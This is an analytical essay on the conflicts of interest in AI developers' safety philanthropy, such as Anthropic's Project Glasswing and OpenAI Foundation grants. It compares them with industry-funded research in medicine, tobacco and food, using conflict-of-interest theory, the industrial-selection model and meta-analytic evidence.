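# Self-interested philanthropy by AI developers: can safety funding that also promotes a company's products be trusted?

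## What AI developers fund in the name of safety, and where the conflict of interest lies

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also pay for work meant to make AI less dangerous. They give money to researchers, software-security groups and organisations that campaign for regulation, and they offer free use of their models to people working on public problems. This funding, whether money, shares, computing access or free products, can also win customers, improve a company's reputation and shape the laws it will have to obey. People therefore disagree about how far to trust it.

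Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, serves both the public and Anthropic. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave early access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, the freely shared code inside most other programs.

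The public gains when someone fixes a flaw, but fixes have lagged far behind discoveries. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws fixed after seven months, out of thousands reported.

Anthropic also benefits. Less than 4% of the sum it announced was cash. The rest was credits for free use of its own models, and companies usually value such credits at list price. For Mythos Preview, the list price was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million tokens written (developers bill by the token, which is a fragment of a word). At those rates, $100 million buys 800 billion written tokens, but Anthropic pays only the cost of running the model, which is lower than the list price if the model sells at a profit. Meanwhile, some of the world's largest software buyers learn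 to use a product that they will later have to pay for.

### What a conflict of interest is

The standard account of this problem comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long had financial ties to the companies whose products they judge. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine, builds on Thompson's work but defines a conflict by risk rather than tendency, as a "set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's decisions or actions about a primary one. The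 idea is older than both texts, and Rodwin points out in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that it had a clear and agreed meaning in law and public policy long before medical writers complained that nobody could define it.

The primary interest is whatever the professional is supposed to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research. The secondary interest is often money, but it can also be promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. Secondary interests are legitimate within limits, and even desirable, and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules focus on money because officials can measure and regulate it more easily than ambition or friendship, though the Institute's committee did not think it more corrupting than either. The committee cited social science research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions,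 and that people may not notice the influence on themselves.

A conflict of interest is a risk that judgment will be biased, and it exists whether or not any bias has occurred. Saying that a researcher has one therefore describes the researcher's situation and does not accuse them of wrongdoing. People who hear the phrase as an insult often reply that they would never let money sway them. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and that a serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive.

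The committee gave several reasons why a better reply, that people should judge the results and ignore the finances, also fails. Many of the people who depend on a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred. Many decisions are also close calls with respectable reasons on each side, so readers have to rely on the decision-maker's good faith. This last reason applies fairly strongly to AI safety, where researchers disagree about which dangers matter most and a funder can find a respectable argument for almost any priority.

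The medical definition needs some care when it moves to AI companies. A doctor accepts a duty to put the patient first, whereas a company ordinarily has no such professional duty towards the public and may spend its money as it likes. The conflict therefore lies with particular people who have taken on a duty to the public, or claimed one:

- A researcher or tester who takes a developer's money owes the public accurate findings, and may want the next grant.
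- A developer's staff who choose what to fund "for safety" have named safety as their aim, and also work for a business that needs revenue.
- The directors of a charitable fund that holds a developer's shares have to serve the charitable purpose, while the fund's wealth depends on the developer's success.

A company might answer that it has two primary duties, one to its shareholders and one to the public. Anthropic's managers could say this because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for businesses that balance profit with a social purpose. The committee used a separate term, conflict of obligation, for a choice between two duties when neither clearly comes first. The answer has some merit for running the company as a whole, but it is weaker for a gift that the company describes as safety work, because the company has then told the public that safety is supposed to come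 first.

Anthropic has acknowledged that some of its work serves both the public and its business. *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, lists research on AI safety and on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), applied biomedical research, and discounts on Claude models for nonprofits and scientific institutions. It states that these have "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", and gives that as the reason for keeping them in-house instead of moving them into a new charitable fund. This is useful evidence because the company itself states the commercial value, so critics do not have to infer it. Such a secondary interest is enough to create a conflict of interest, but the statement does not show whether it has distorted any of the research.

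### Who gives the money

Some safety funding comes directly from a company's budget. In July 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, bringing its total support for the group to $40 million (Anthropic, 2026). Public First Action is a nonpartisan organisation that educates the public about AI and works with politicians who favour safeguards. The company that picks the recipient also stands to gain or lose from the recipient's work.

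Other money comes from foundations or funds that hold a developer's shares. The largest is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that put the foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. One of the foundation's three programmes, AI Resilience, supports technical work on reducing AI's risks. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic will wholly own, is to receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a set baseline. Anthropic presents this link to growth as an advantage, since a more valuable company would devote a larger share of itself to the public good. The link also means that a research finding that damaged the company would reduce the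 value of the fund that paid for the research.

The third source is the private wealth of founders, employees and investors. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued that pledge at $112 billion, using the price at which the company listed on the stock market in November. A month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had estimated its value from the last private share price at nearly $80 billion, and noted that the company describes the pledge in its own filing as voluntary and revocable. The gap between the two estimates is a fair indication of how much the value of such pledges depends on the company's success.

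Employees who donate privately can weaken that tie by selling their shares and investing elsewhere. They then no longer lose money when the company does badly, though they may stay loyal to former colleagues. For now most of the wealth remains in shares, and Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. Much of the money will also go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health and animal welfare. The sums are still large enough to divide the likely recipients. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes disagreement over whether a large influx of Anthropic money would be good for nonprofits aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which kinds of giving do the most good.

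### What form the gift takes

Cash gives the recipient the most freedom. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two security bodies, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money, which makes it harder for any one donor to influence how it is spent. A gift of shares, such as the one planned for the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, can grow to many times its original value, but it gives the recipient a financial stake in the donor's success.

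Product credits tie the recipient to the giver's product. Anthropic, for example, offers researchers studying rare genetic diseases up to $50,000 in Claude credits over six months. This is a science grant rather than safety funding, but it shows how credits restrict recipients. A laboratory cannot use them to pay a technician, buy equipment or try a competitor's model.

Developers also give staff time. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme, part of its "Cyber Mission", that sends engineers to work on site with the people who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks. Such expertise is scarce, and a grant of the same value might not buy it. But the engineers also learn what a valuable class of customer needs.

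Access to data may matter more to researchers than other kinds of support, because only the developer holds full records of how people use its models. The Anthropic Economic Index connector, for example, lets anyone explore data about AI and work through Claude, so it also brings people to Anthropic's product.

Donors can design a gift to avoid such ties. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 community nonprofits, arts groups and newsrooms. It calls the programme "product-agnostic", meaning that recipients may use any company's AI tools or none. These are community grants, not safety funding. The design removes the incentive for recipients to choose OpenAI's products, but a milder conflict of interest remains. The programme supports nonprofits that are exploring uses of AI, and a foundation that owns a large part of an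 AI company gains when more people use AI.

### What the giver can get back

Sales are the most direct return to a developer. Claude Corps, an Anthropic programme that pays fellows to work with nonprofits, offers at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant each and free credits to use Claude, according to Fortune (2026). The programme gives the hosts help that many could not afford, and it also familiarises staff at several hundred organisations with Anthropic's product.

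The benefit to a company's reputation is harder to value in dollars. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, noted that Anthropic was preparing a record stock-market listing and that the public was becoming more hostile to AI. The timing alone cannot establish the motive, because it is equally consistent with a wish to impress investors and voters and with founders who had long meant to give and wanted to commit the company before its shares began trading publicly.

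Of the benefits a company can get from such funding, influence on law has the widest consequences. Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its donations on any candidate's election, and some of the policies Anthropic favours would constrain the company itself, including independent evaluation, civil penalties and a government power to block dangerous models. It also supports policies that would hamper competitors, such as tighter export controls on advanced chips and measures against distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Someone with no stake in Anthropic could favour all of these policies on national security grounds, but Anthropic would still profit from some of them. Its announcement also cites Project Glasswing as a reason for lawmakers to act, so the company used donated security work to help argue for the laws it prefers.

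A developer can also learn about flaws early. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had used its models to find more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software, of which people had been able to check about 6,000. Anthropic learned from Glasswing how such work goes and where it stalls, and used that experience to build a free scanning service. Similarly, a developer that pays outsiders to test its own models can learn of a fault before its customers and regulators do. The public also benefits if the developer fixes the fault, but it may lose out if the developer can decide whether the testers publish.

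Developers could plausibly benefit in two more ways, though the gifts described above offer no direct evidence of either. Grants could help a developer hire, by introducing it to able researchers and by making it more attractive to people who worry about AI. A developer sued over harm to a user could also point to its safety spending as a sign that it took care.

### Four questions about trust

"Can it be trusted?" runs together several questions that need different evidence:

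- Does the gift reduce harm, compared with what would have happened without it?
- Are the findings that it pays for reliable?
- Is the choice of problems sound, or does the money favour problems that suit the giver?
- Does the gift buy silence or influence, among the recipients or in government?

A single gift can produce trustworthy findings without reducing much harm. Project Glasswing has had modest success in reducing harm so far, and Anthropic itself wrote in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Its findings are fairly easy to trust, because a programmer who receives a report of a flaw can test whether the flaw exists, whoever paid for the search. Readers can't so quickly check a study of whether chatbots harm depressed teenagers, so they have to rely much more on the researchers' independence.

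Anthropic's choice of problem raises more doubt. Insecure software is an urgent danger, but the proposed remedy is Anthropic's own most advanced product. The company therefore had a commercial reason to choose this problem over dangers that call for selling less AI or selling it more slowly. The choice may still have been right, since Anthropic built the model and knew before almost anyone else what it could do.

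It is hard for outsiders to tell whether funding influences what recipients say or keeps them silent. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* praises the project as help for overstretched volunteers who face a wave of AI-discovered flaws. The foundation was a launch partner, and $2.5 million of Anthropic's donations went through it to the two security bodies that manage the March grants. The remaining $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, another steward of open-source code. The Linux Foundation knows the volunteers' difficulties better than most, and its praise may be sincere, but outsiders cannot tell from that praise whether it would have criticised the project if the project had deserved it.

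## Theory: how a funder's interest can bias safety work, and why it might not

Critics of safety funding by AI developers can seldom see how a grant changed a particular study, so they argue from the companies' incentives. Their argument has four steps:

1. The company profits if certain harms stay unproven.
2. It controls money and data that researchers need.
3. That control shapes what researchers study.
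4. The resulting evidence therefore makes the company's products look safer than they are.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about social media, search engines and AI. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI companies by comparing them with tobacco firms.

### Testing the argument for distrust

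Whether a company benefits from doubt about a harm depends on who suffers it. If a chatbot worsens some users' depression, the users suffer most of the harm, and proof could bring the company lawsuits, new rules and lost customers, so it does better while the question stays open. If thieves copy the company's model, or a faulty AI agent deletes a business customer's files, the company loses money and wants to find the cause. Even then, it may have equally good reason to keep the results private.

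AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in that some of their leaders talk openly about the dangers of their products. Hiscott acknowledges this but mentions a cynical explanation, that leaders who stress the risks may persuade regulators that only they can manage them. Sincere worry would explain the same behaviour. The cynical explanation also makes the argument for distrust hard to refute, because a company would seem to serve itself whether it played a risk down or up. A fairer test is to pick a particular harm and ask what the company would lose if that harm were proven.

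Governments and charities fund safety research alongside AI developers. The Alignment Project, for example, is a fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its backers include the UK AI Security Institute, Canadian and Australian government bodies, several charitable funds, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

Developers have tighter control over data, since only they have full records of how people use their models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that this evidence could lead to regulation of the companies that hold it. Developers sometimes give outsiders access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models and safeguards on site, under rules that cover conflicts of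 interest and publication. They can learn far more this way than from the public product, but their access still depends on OpenAI's consent.

Control over money and data can shape research even if nobody plans to bias it, because researchers study what they can get money and data for. Social media companies used to give academics plenty of data on what users posted and shared, but almost none on how recommendation algorithms chose what users saw, so academics mostly studied users. Pooled funds and unrestricted grants weaken a funder's control over what gets studied.

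However, steering research toward certain problems is different from skewing its results, and the argument often moves too quickly from one to the other. Accurate studies of a few chosen problems mislead people only if they assume those studies cover the whole field. For the findings to be skewed, something in how researchers produce the studies has to bias the results. Researchers have measured such bias in sponsored studies of drugs, tobacco and sugary drinks. Whether it could also arise in AI research depends on what causes it.

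### How a company can tilt the evidence

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe several mechanisms, most of which involve no fraud. They start from the usual path to regulation, in which someone notices a possible harm, researchers establish that the product causes it, and someone shows that a remedy works. A company can intervene at each step.

The simplest way for a company to bias safety work is to bury its internal research. In the late 1970s, Exxon produced accurate forecasts of global warming but did not disclose them. More recently, four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on the dangers its apps and virtual-reality headsets posed to children. They also reported that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect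 minors' privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think companies have probably suppressed much more work than such leaks reveal. They may be right, but leaks cannot confirm this because nobody outside the companies knows how many internal studies exist.

A company can also mislead by choosing which results to publish. A paper by Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts at once. The bans came during the protests of 2020, when hate speech was peaking on every platform, so it might have fallen anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on a remedy that failed, and they doubt that this one was the company's first attempt. If a company tried twenty useless remedies, on average one would pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck, and even an accurate paper about that one alone would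 mislead readers.

Design bias comes from the many decisions that go into a study, such as whom to observe, for how long, and what counts as a positive result. Researchers often decide whether a result is positive using a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one they found if there were no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

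In a 2010 study that looked for benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers used a p-value threshold of 0.1 for significance. Meta and academic researchers used a stricter standard when they later looked for possible harm to the 2020 US election. In one experiment, giving up the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. The team then corrected for the number of outcomes it had tested, since some would look significant by chance. The corrected p-value was 0.076, so the team did not count the effect as significant, although it would have met the threshold used in the 2010 study.

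The correction was good statistical practice. The two studies were many years apart, and a change in one candidate's vote is not clearly a harm. The example therefore does not show that anyone set the thresholds to flatter Meta. Still, a reader who only counted significant results would get too favourable a picture.

The length of a study can have a similar effect. Many experiments ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks. If depression or political hostility builds up over years, a few weeks away may not undo it, and the researchers will find little or no harm.

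Industrial distraction works even when every finding is true. Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on how lack of exercise causes obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on how asbestos causes lung cancer. Both are real causes. But someone who knows that obesity is common, and keeps hearing that inactivity explains it, will reasonably suppose that sugary drinks explain less of it. Technology companies have supported research on labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing false stories, which directs attention to users' behaviour and away from the product's design. This research may also reduce the spread of false stories, so people cannot tell from its usefulness why a company paid for it.

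Companies can also restrict the data that independent researchers need. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no indication that the fault was deliberate. They object that Meta had little incentive to share the data quickly and correctly, and that researchers had nothing to check it against.

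Even a close partnership may leave researchers uninformed. During the joint research on the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content on its platforms, and the researchers' published work did not at first disclose them. Meta may have had good reason to introduce the measures during an election. But the journals' reviewers did not know about them, so they could not consider whether the platforms were less harmful than usual during the study.

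Nearly all these examples come from social media or older industries. They show that companies can tilt evidence in these ways, but not how often AI developers do so, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose the cases to support an argument. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also do not want to separate companies from universities completely. They accept that collaboration can give academics data they could not otherwise get and carry academic ideas into real products.

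### Industrial selection: honest researchers in a biased field

A company can bias a field without secrecy by finding honest researchers whose methods already produce results it likes and funding more of their work. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) attributes one of the worst drug disasters in US history partly to this kind of selective funding.

Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, and in the 1970s cardiologists hoped that drugs to suppress them would save lives, but they disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years and was expensive. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies,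 the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views stayed much the same, kept receiving money, published many papers and gained influence.

A large trial finally counted deaths and found in 1989 that the drugs greatly increased them. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. Several industry-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which supports Holman and Bruner's view that the companies had not needed to corrupt anyone.

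Suppose, for example, that a product causes some harm. Fifty researchers use a sensitive method that finds the harm 80% of the time, and fifty use a weak method that finds it 40% of the time. If each completes one study a year, 60 of the 100 studies find the harm. Now the company pays to double the output of the researchers who use the weak method. They complete 100 studies and find the harm in 40, while the other researchers still find it in 40 of their 50. The share of studies that find the harm has fallen from 60% to 53% (80 of 150), even though every study is honest.

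A drop of that size would change few people's minds, but it can grow. Suppose new researchers learn their methods from whoever publishes most. The weak method now accounts for two-thirds of all studies, so two-thirds of the next generation learn it. If the company keeps doubling the output of researchers who use the weak method, only 48% of studies will find the harm, and someone who counts studies will think most of the evidence suggests there is no harm. If the company stops paying then, the share of studies that find the harm recovers only to 53%, because the new researchers still use the methods they learned.

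Holman and Bruner tested a fuller version of this idea in a computer simulation of 20 researchers who choose between two options:

- **The options.** Giving no drug succeeds 50% of the time, and giving the drug succeeds 45% of the time.
- **Learning.** In each round, the researchers test whichever option they think better, then update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, using their own results and their neighbours'.
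- **Methods.** Each researcher's method makes the options look somewhat better or worse than they are, by a random amount.
- **Funding.** The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method flatters the drug by more than a set margin.
- **Turnover.** Researchers occasionally leave. A newcomer copies the methods of an existing researcher, with a probability equal to that researcher's share of all the trials.

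In the simulation, money cannot change what researchers believe, so any bias has to come from the company's choice of whom to fund, which is called industrial selection. Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made it less likely still. Industrial selection did not occur when all the researchers used the same method, because the company had no reason to prefer one over another.

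In the simulation, public funding also made the bias worse when the agency gave it to the most productive researchers, because company money had helped to make them productive. The same thing happens in the invented example. If an agency paid for one extra study by each of the 50 most productive researchers, all the money would go to users of the weak method, and the share of studies finding the harm would fall from 53% to 50%. If the agency ignored company-funded studies when it judged productivity, all the researchers would tie, and splitting the money evenly between the two methods would raise the share to 55%.

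The simulated researchers accept one another's data without question, whereas real scientists argue about methods, and a careful reviewer would give less weight to a method known to miss half of what a better one finds. But people often learn which method was better only afterwards. The invented example also assumes that the harm is real. If it were not, the method that found harm more often would be raising more false alarms, and the researchers the company favoured would be more accurate. Industrial selection is therefore a reason to examine which methods a developer funds, but a developer's preference for a method does not prove that the method is bad.

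### The case for self-interested giving

Defenders of developers' safety funding argue that the same self-interest gives a developer reason to prevent accidents, because accidents caused by its systems can lose it customers, staff and political goodwill. Its engineers know those systems better than anyone else. It may also pay for work that nobody else would fund.

The general form of this defence predates the AI industry. In *The Competitive Advantage of Corporate Philanthropy*, Porter and Kramer (2002) answered the economist Milton Friedman, who thought companies should leave charity to their shareholders. They agreed with him about most corporate giving, which they found scattered and aimed at goodwill. But they argued that when gifts improve the conditions a company depends on and draw on its particular skills, the company can do more good than other donors with the same money.

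Their main example was Cisco, which makes equipment for computer networks. A shortage of people who could run networks was holding back its sales, so Cisco created a training programme for schools and colleges. By 2002, it had spent about $150 million, and more than 115,000 students had graduated. Competitors could hire those graduates too, but Cisco, as the market leader, stood to gain most from a larger market. A leading AI developer might similarly pay for safety work that also helps its rivals, because a serious accident at any company could frighten customers away from all of them.

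On this view, a commercial benefit is grounds for confidence, because it gives the company a reason to do the work well and to continue. Porter and Kramer proposed an acid test, which is whether the change a gift aims for would be so useful to the company that it would pursue it "even if no one ever knew about it". The tobacco company Philip Morris would probably have failed, since it gave $75 million to charity in 1999 and then launched a $100 million advertising campaign to publicise the gifts. A developer whose business relies on secure software could pass the test with a security grant.

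Porter and Kramer built their case on selected successes, and Kramer ran a consulting firm that stood to benefit from interest in the subject. Their reasoning runs into a more serious problem when it is applied to research instead of training. Safety research can show that the funder's product is dangerous, a risk Cisco did not face when it taught students to manage networks. The acid test does not help here, because it identifies gifts that suit the company but not research that the company would rather nobody did.

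OpenAI has offered a current version of the defence in two announcements, each describing a benefit that the public and the company could share. In February 2026, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. It said that no single organisation could ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) would be safe and benefit everyone, and that OpenAI wanted to support ideas that researchers could pursue outside the leading laboratories. In November, *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* pledged $2 million for shared ways to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children, partly to help inform safer products.

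The claim about expertise is the strongest part of the defence, although the same inside knowledge would help a company hide a problem. The claim that nobody else would pay is doubtful for the Alignment Project, since governments and charities fund it too. OpenAI's money may still have let the fund support more research, unless another donor would have given the money instead. The claim about accidents holds only to the extent that the company itself bears the losses.

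### What a company funds and what it leaves

The defence and the critique can both be right about the same company. Suppose a developer is considering two projects. Project X is a tool that finds flaws in customers' software. Project Y is a study that would show how one of the developer's products injures some users. The study would let other users avoid the injury, but it would also help injured users sue.

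| | Project X | Project Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the project | 10 | 10 |
| Harm prevented | 30 | 100 |
| Further effect on the company | Earns 12 | Costs 5 in liability |
| Company's net result | Gains 2 | Loses 15 |

A company that considers only its own finances funds X and not Y. Defenders can point out that X prevented harm worth 30 at a cost of 10, while critics can reply that the company chose the project that prevented less harm and that its list of funded projects is a poor guide to which dangers matter most. Both can be right without anyone having lied or falsified a result.

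Suppose a company funds project X, which is worth 30 to the public, instead of project Y, which is worth 100. If nobody else would have funded Y, the public is clearly better off. But if a government was ready to pay for Y and dropped it because the publicity around X persuaded officials that the industry was already handling safety, the public gains 30 and loses 100. Critics who call a useful grant a distraction are claiming that it displaced other work, and they need some evidence that it did.

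The company's choice also depends on the law. Suppose courts would eventually make it pay 20 for the injuries that Y could have prevented. Funding Y would then cost 15 and save 20, for a gain of 5, which is more than it earns from X. Defenders who say that developers suffer from accidents are therefore relying on someone, such as a court, a regulator or a customer, to impose losses large enough to make work like Y worth funding.

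The company's values could also change the result. If its managers gave harm to the public 15% as much weight as the company's own money, they would break even on Y. AI developers that profess a public mission might well give it that much weight. An outsider can't tell whether they do from seeing them fund X, because a selfish company would fund X too. A grant for something like Y would be much better evidence of their motives.

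Another funder has to take up the safety research that a company doesn't fund. *The case for independent AI safety funding* makes this argument for donors outside the industry. It appeared soon after the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced $10 million for an AI Safety Fund. That fund concentrated on tests for dangerous abilities and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The article argues that companies prefer research that suits their strengths and finances, and that outside researchers may feel freer to criticise. It lists several subjects that the large laboratories neglected, including alignment theory and resistance to deliberate attacks.

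Independent funders who make this case also have an interest in persuading donors that companies leave important work undone, because they compete for donations. A fund whose donors fear AI could come to prefer research that confirms those fears. Readers can at least check the list of neglected subjects against what developers now fund. Part of the list looks dated, since OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project is meant to support conceptual approaches. That grant still resembles Project X more than Project Y, because better ways to control AI systems would also make OpenAI's models easier to sell.

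## Statistical evidence from medicine, tobacco, food and corporate giving

Companies in medicine, tobacco and food have funded research for so long that researchers can count how often the results favour the sponsor. The researchers gather many studies of one subject, group them by funder, and compare how often the studies in each group reached the conclusion a sponsor would want. Economists have used related methods to test whether companies' charitable gifts follow their political interests.

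### Reviews of sugary drinks and passive smoking

*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks make people gain weight. A systematic review searches for all the studies of a question and summarises them. One review reached separate conclusions for adults and children, so there were 18 conclusions. Two researchers classified them without knowing who had paid for each review or what ties its authors had.

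Authors with financial ties to the food industry reached six of the conclusions, and five of those six (83%) were that sugary drinks had no clear link to weight. Two of the other 12 conclusions (17%) were the same. Authors with ties were therefore five times as likely to find no clear link (a risk ratio of 5).

With so few reviews, the ratio is imprecise. If one of the five had reached the opposite conclusion, the ratio would have been 4. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.29 to 19.34. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true difference could be slight or very large.

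The five reviews mostly concluded that the evidence was too weak or inconsistent to decide whether sugary drinks are harmful, not that the drinks are harmless. That is enough to delay a tax or a warning label. All five had ties to sugar or soft-drink interests, such as Coca-Cola or a beverage trade association. The sixth review, the one exception, had money from the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which presumably had less reason to defend sugar.

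When two groups of reviews disagree, the disagreement does not show which group is wrong, and independent researchers can be biased too. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that the newest evidence, including the two largest and best trials in children, supported a link with weight gain. The reviews with industry ties were therefore probably further from the truth.

Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight show a similar gap. According to the final figures in *Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020), authors with financial ties to the food industry reached favourable conclusions in 18 of 22 reviews, compared with 1 of 9 for authors without such ties.

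*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. According to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reviews by authors with tobacco ties were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful.

That wording is misleading, because 88 is an odds ratio, not a risk ratio. Odds compare the number of times something happens with the number of times it does not. Suppose 90 of 100 reviews by authors with ties called passive smoking harmless, and 10 of 100 other reviews did. The risk ratio would be 9, but the odds ratio would be 81, because the odds would be 90 to 10 in the first group and 10 to 90 in the second. The difference in the real reviews was still very large. Three quarters of them did not disclose who had funded them,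 so most readers could not have taken the funding into account. We cannot tell from the odds ratio whether money changed the authors' minds or whether tobacco companies sought out people who already doubted the harm, as the theory of industrial selection would predict.

### Drug trials

The standard comparison for drugs and medical devices is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that each compared sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table gives the main risk ratios for industry-sponsored studies compared with the rest.

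| What the reviewers compared | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| The study has satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
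| The conclusions agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

These ratios are much smaller than the one for sugary drinks, but they are based on far more evidence. If half of independent studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. The reviewers had moderate confidence in the ratio for effectiveness and low confidence in the ratio for conclusions. The four papers on harms were too few to show whether sponsorship makes a difference, although harms matter most for a comparison with AI safety.

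The reviewers' search ended in 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials paid for by industry alone and 80% of the 106 with mixed funding. Both groups had industry funding, so the comparison does not show what independent researchers would have found.

Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* describes an analysis in which 85% of industry-funded trials had positive outcomes, compared with 50% of government-funded ones. Part of this gap may have a cause other than bias, since the industry trials tended to come later in a drug's development, when researchers already had good reason to think it worked.

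*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this problem by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. It covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

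Comparisons with a placebo showed the same pattern. When the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine sponsored the trial, 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, compared with 31% on the placebo. In trials it did not sponsor, the figures were 25% and 23%. Across all the drugs, sponsorship by the manufacturer raised a drug's reported advantage by 49%. This estimated effect shrank somewhat, but did not disappear, when Oostrom accounted for how long each drug had been on the market.

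### How a well-run trial can still mislead

The Cochrane reviewers found that sponsored trials were about as good as other trials at assigning patients to treatments at random and keeping track of them afterwards. Sponsored trials were better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). The reviewers concluded that standard checks of a trial's quality could not explain the bias.

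Those checks mainly establish whether a trial answers its research question soundly, not whether that question was a fair one. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Doctors cannot learn from such a trial, even a perfectly run one, whether a competitor's cheaper drug works better.

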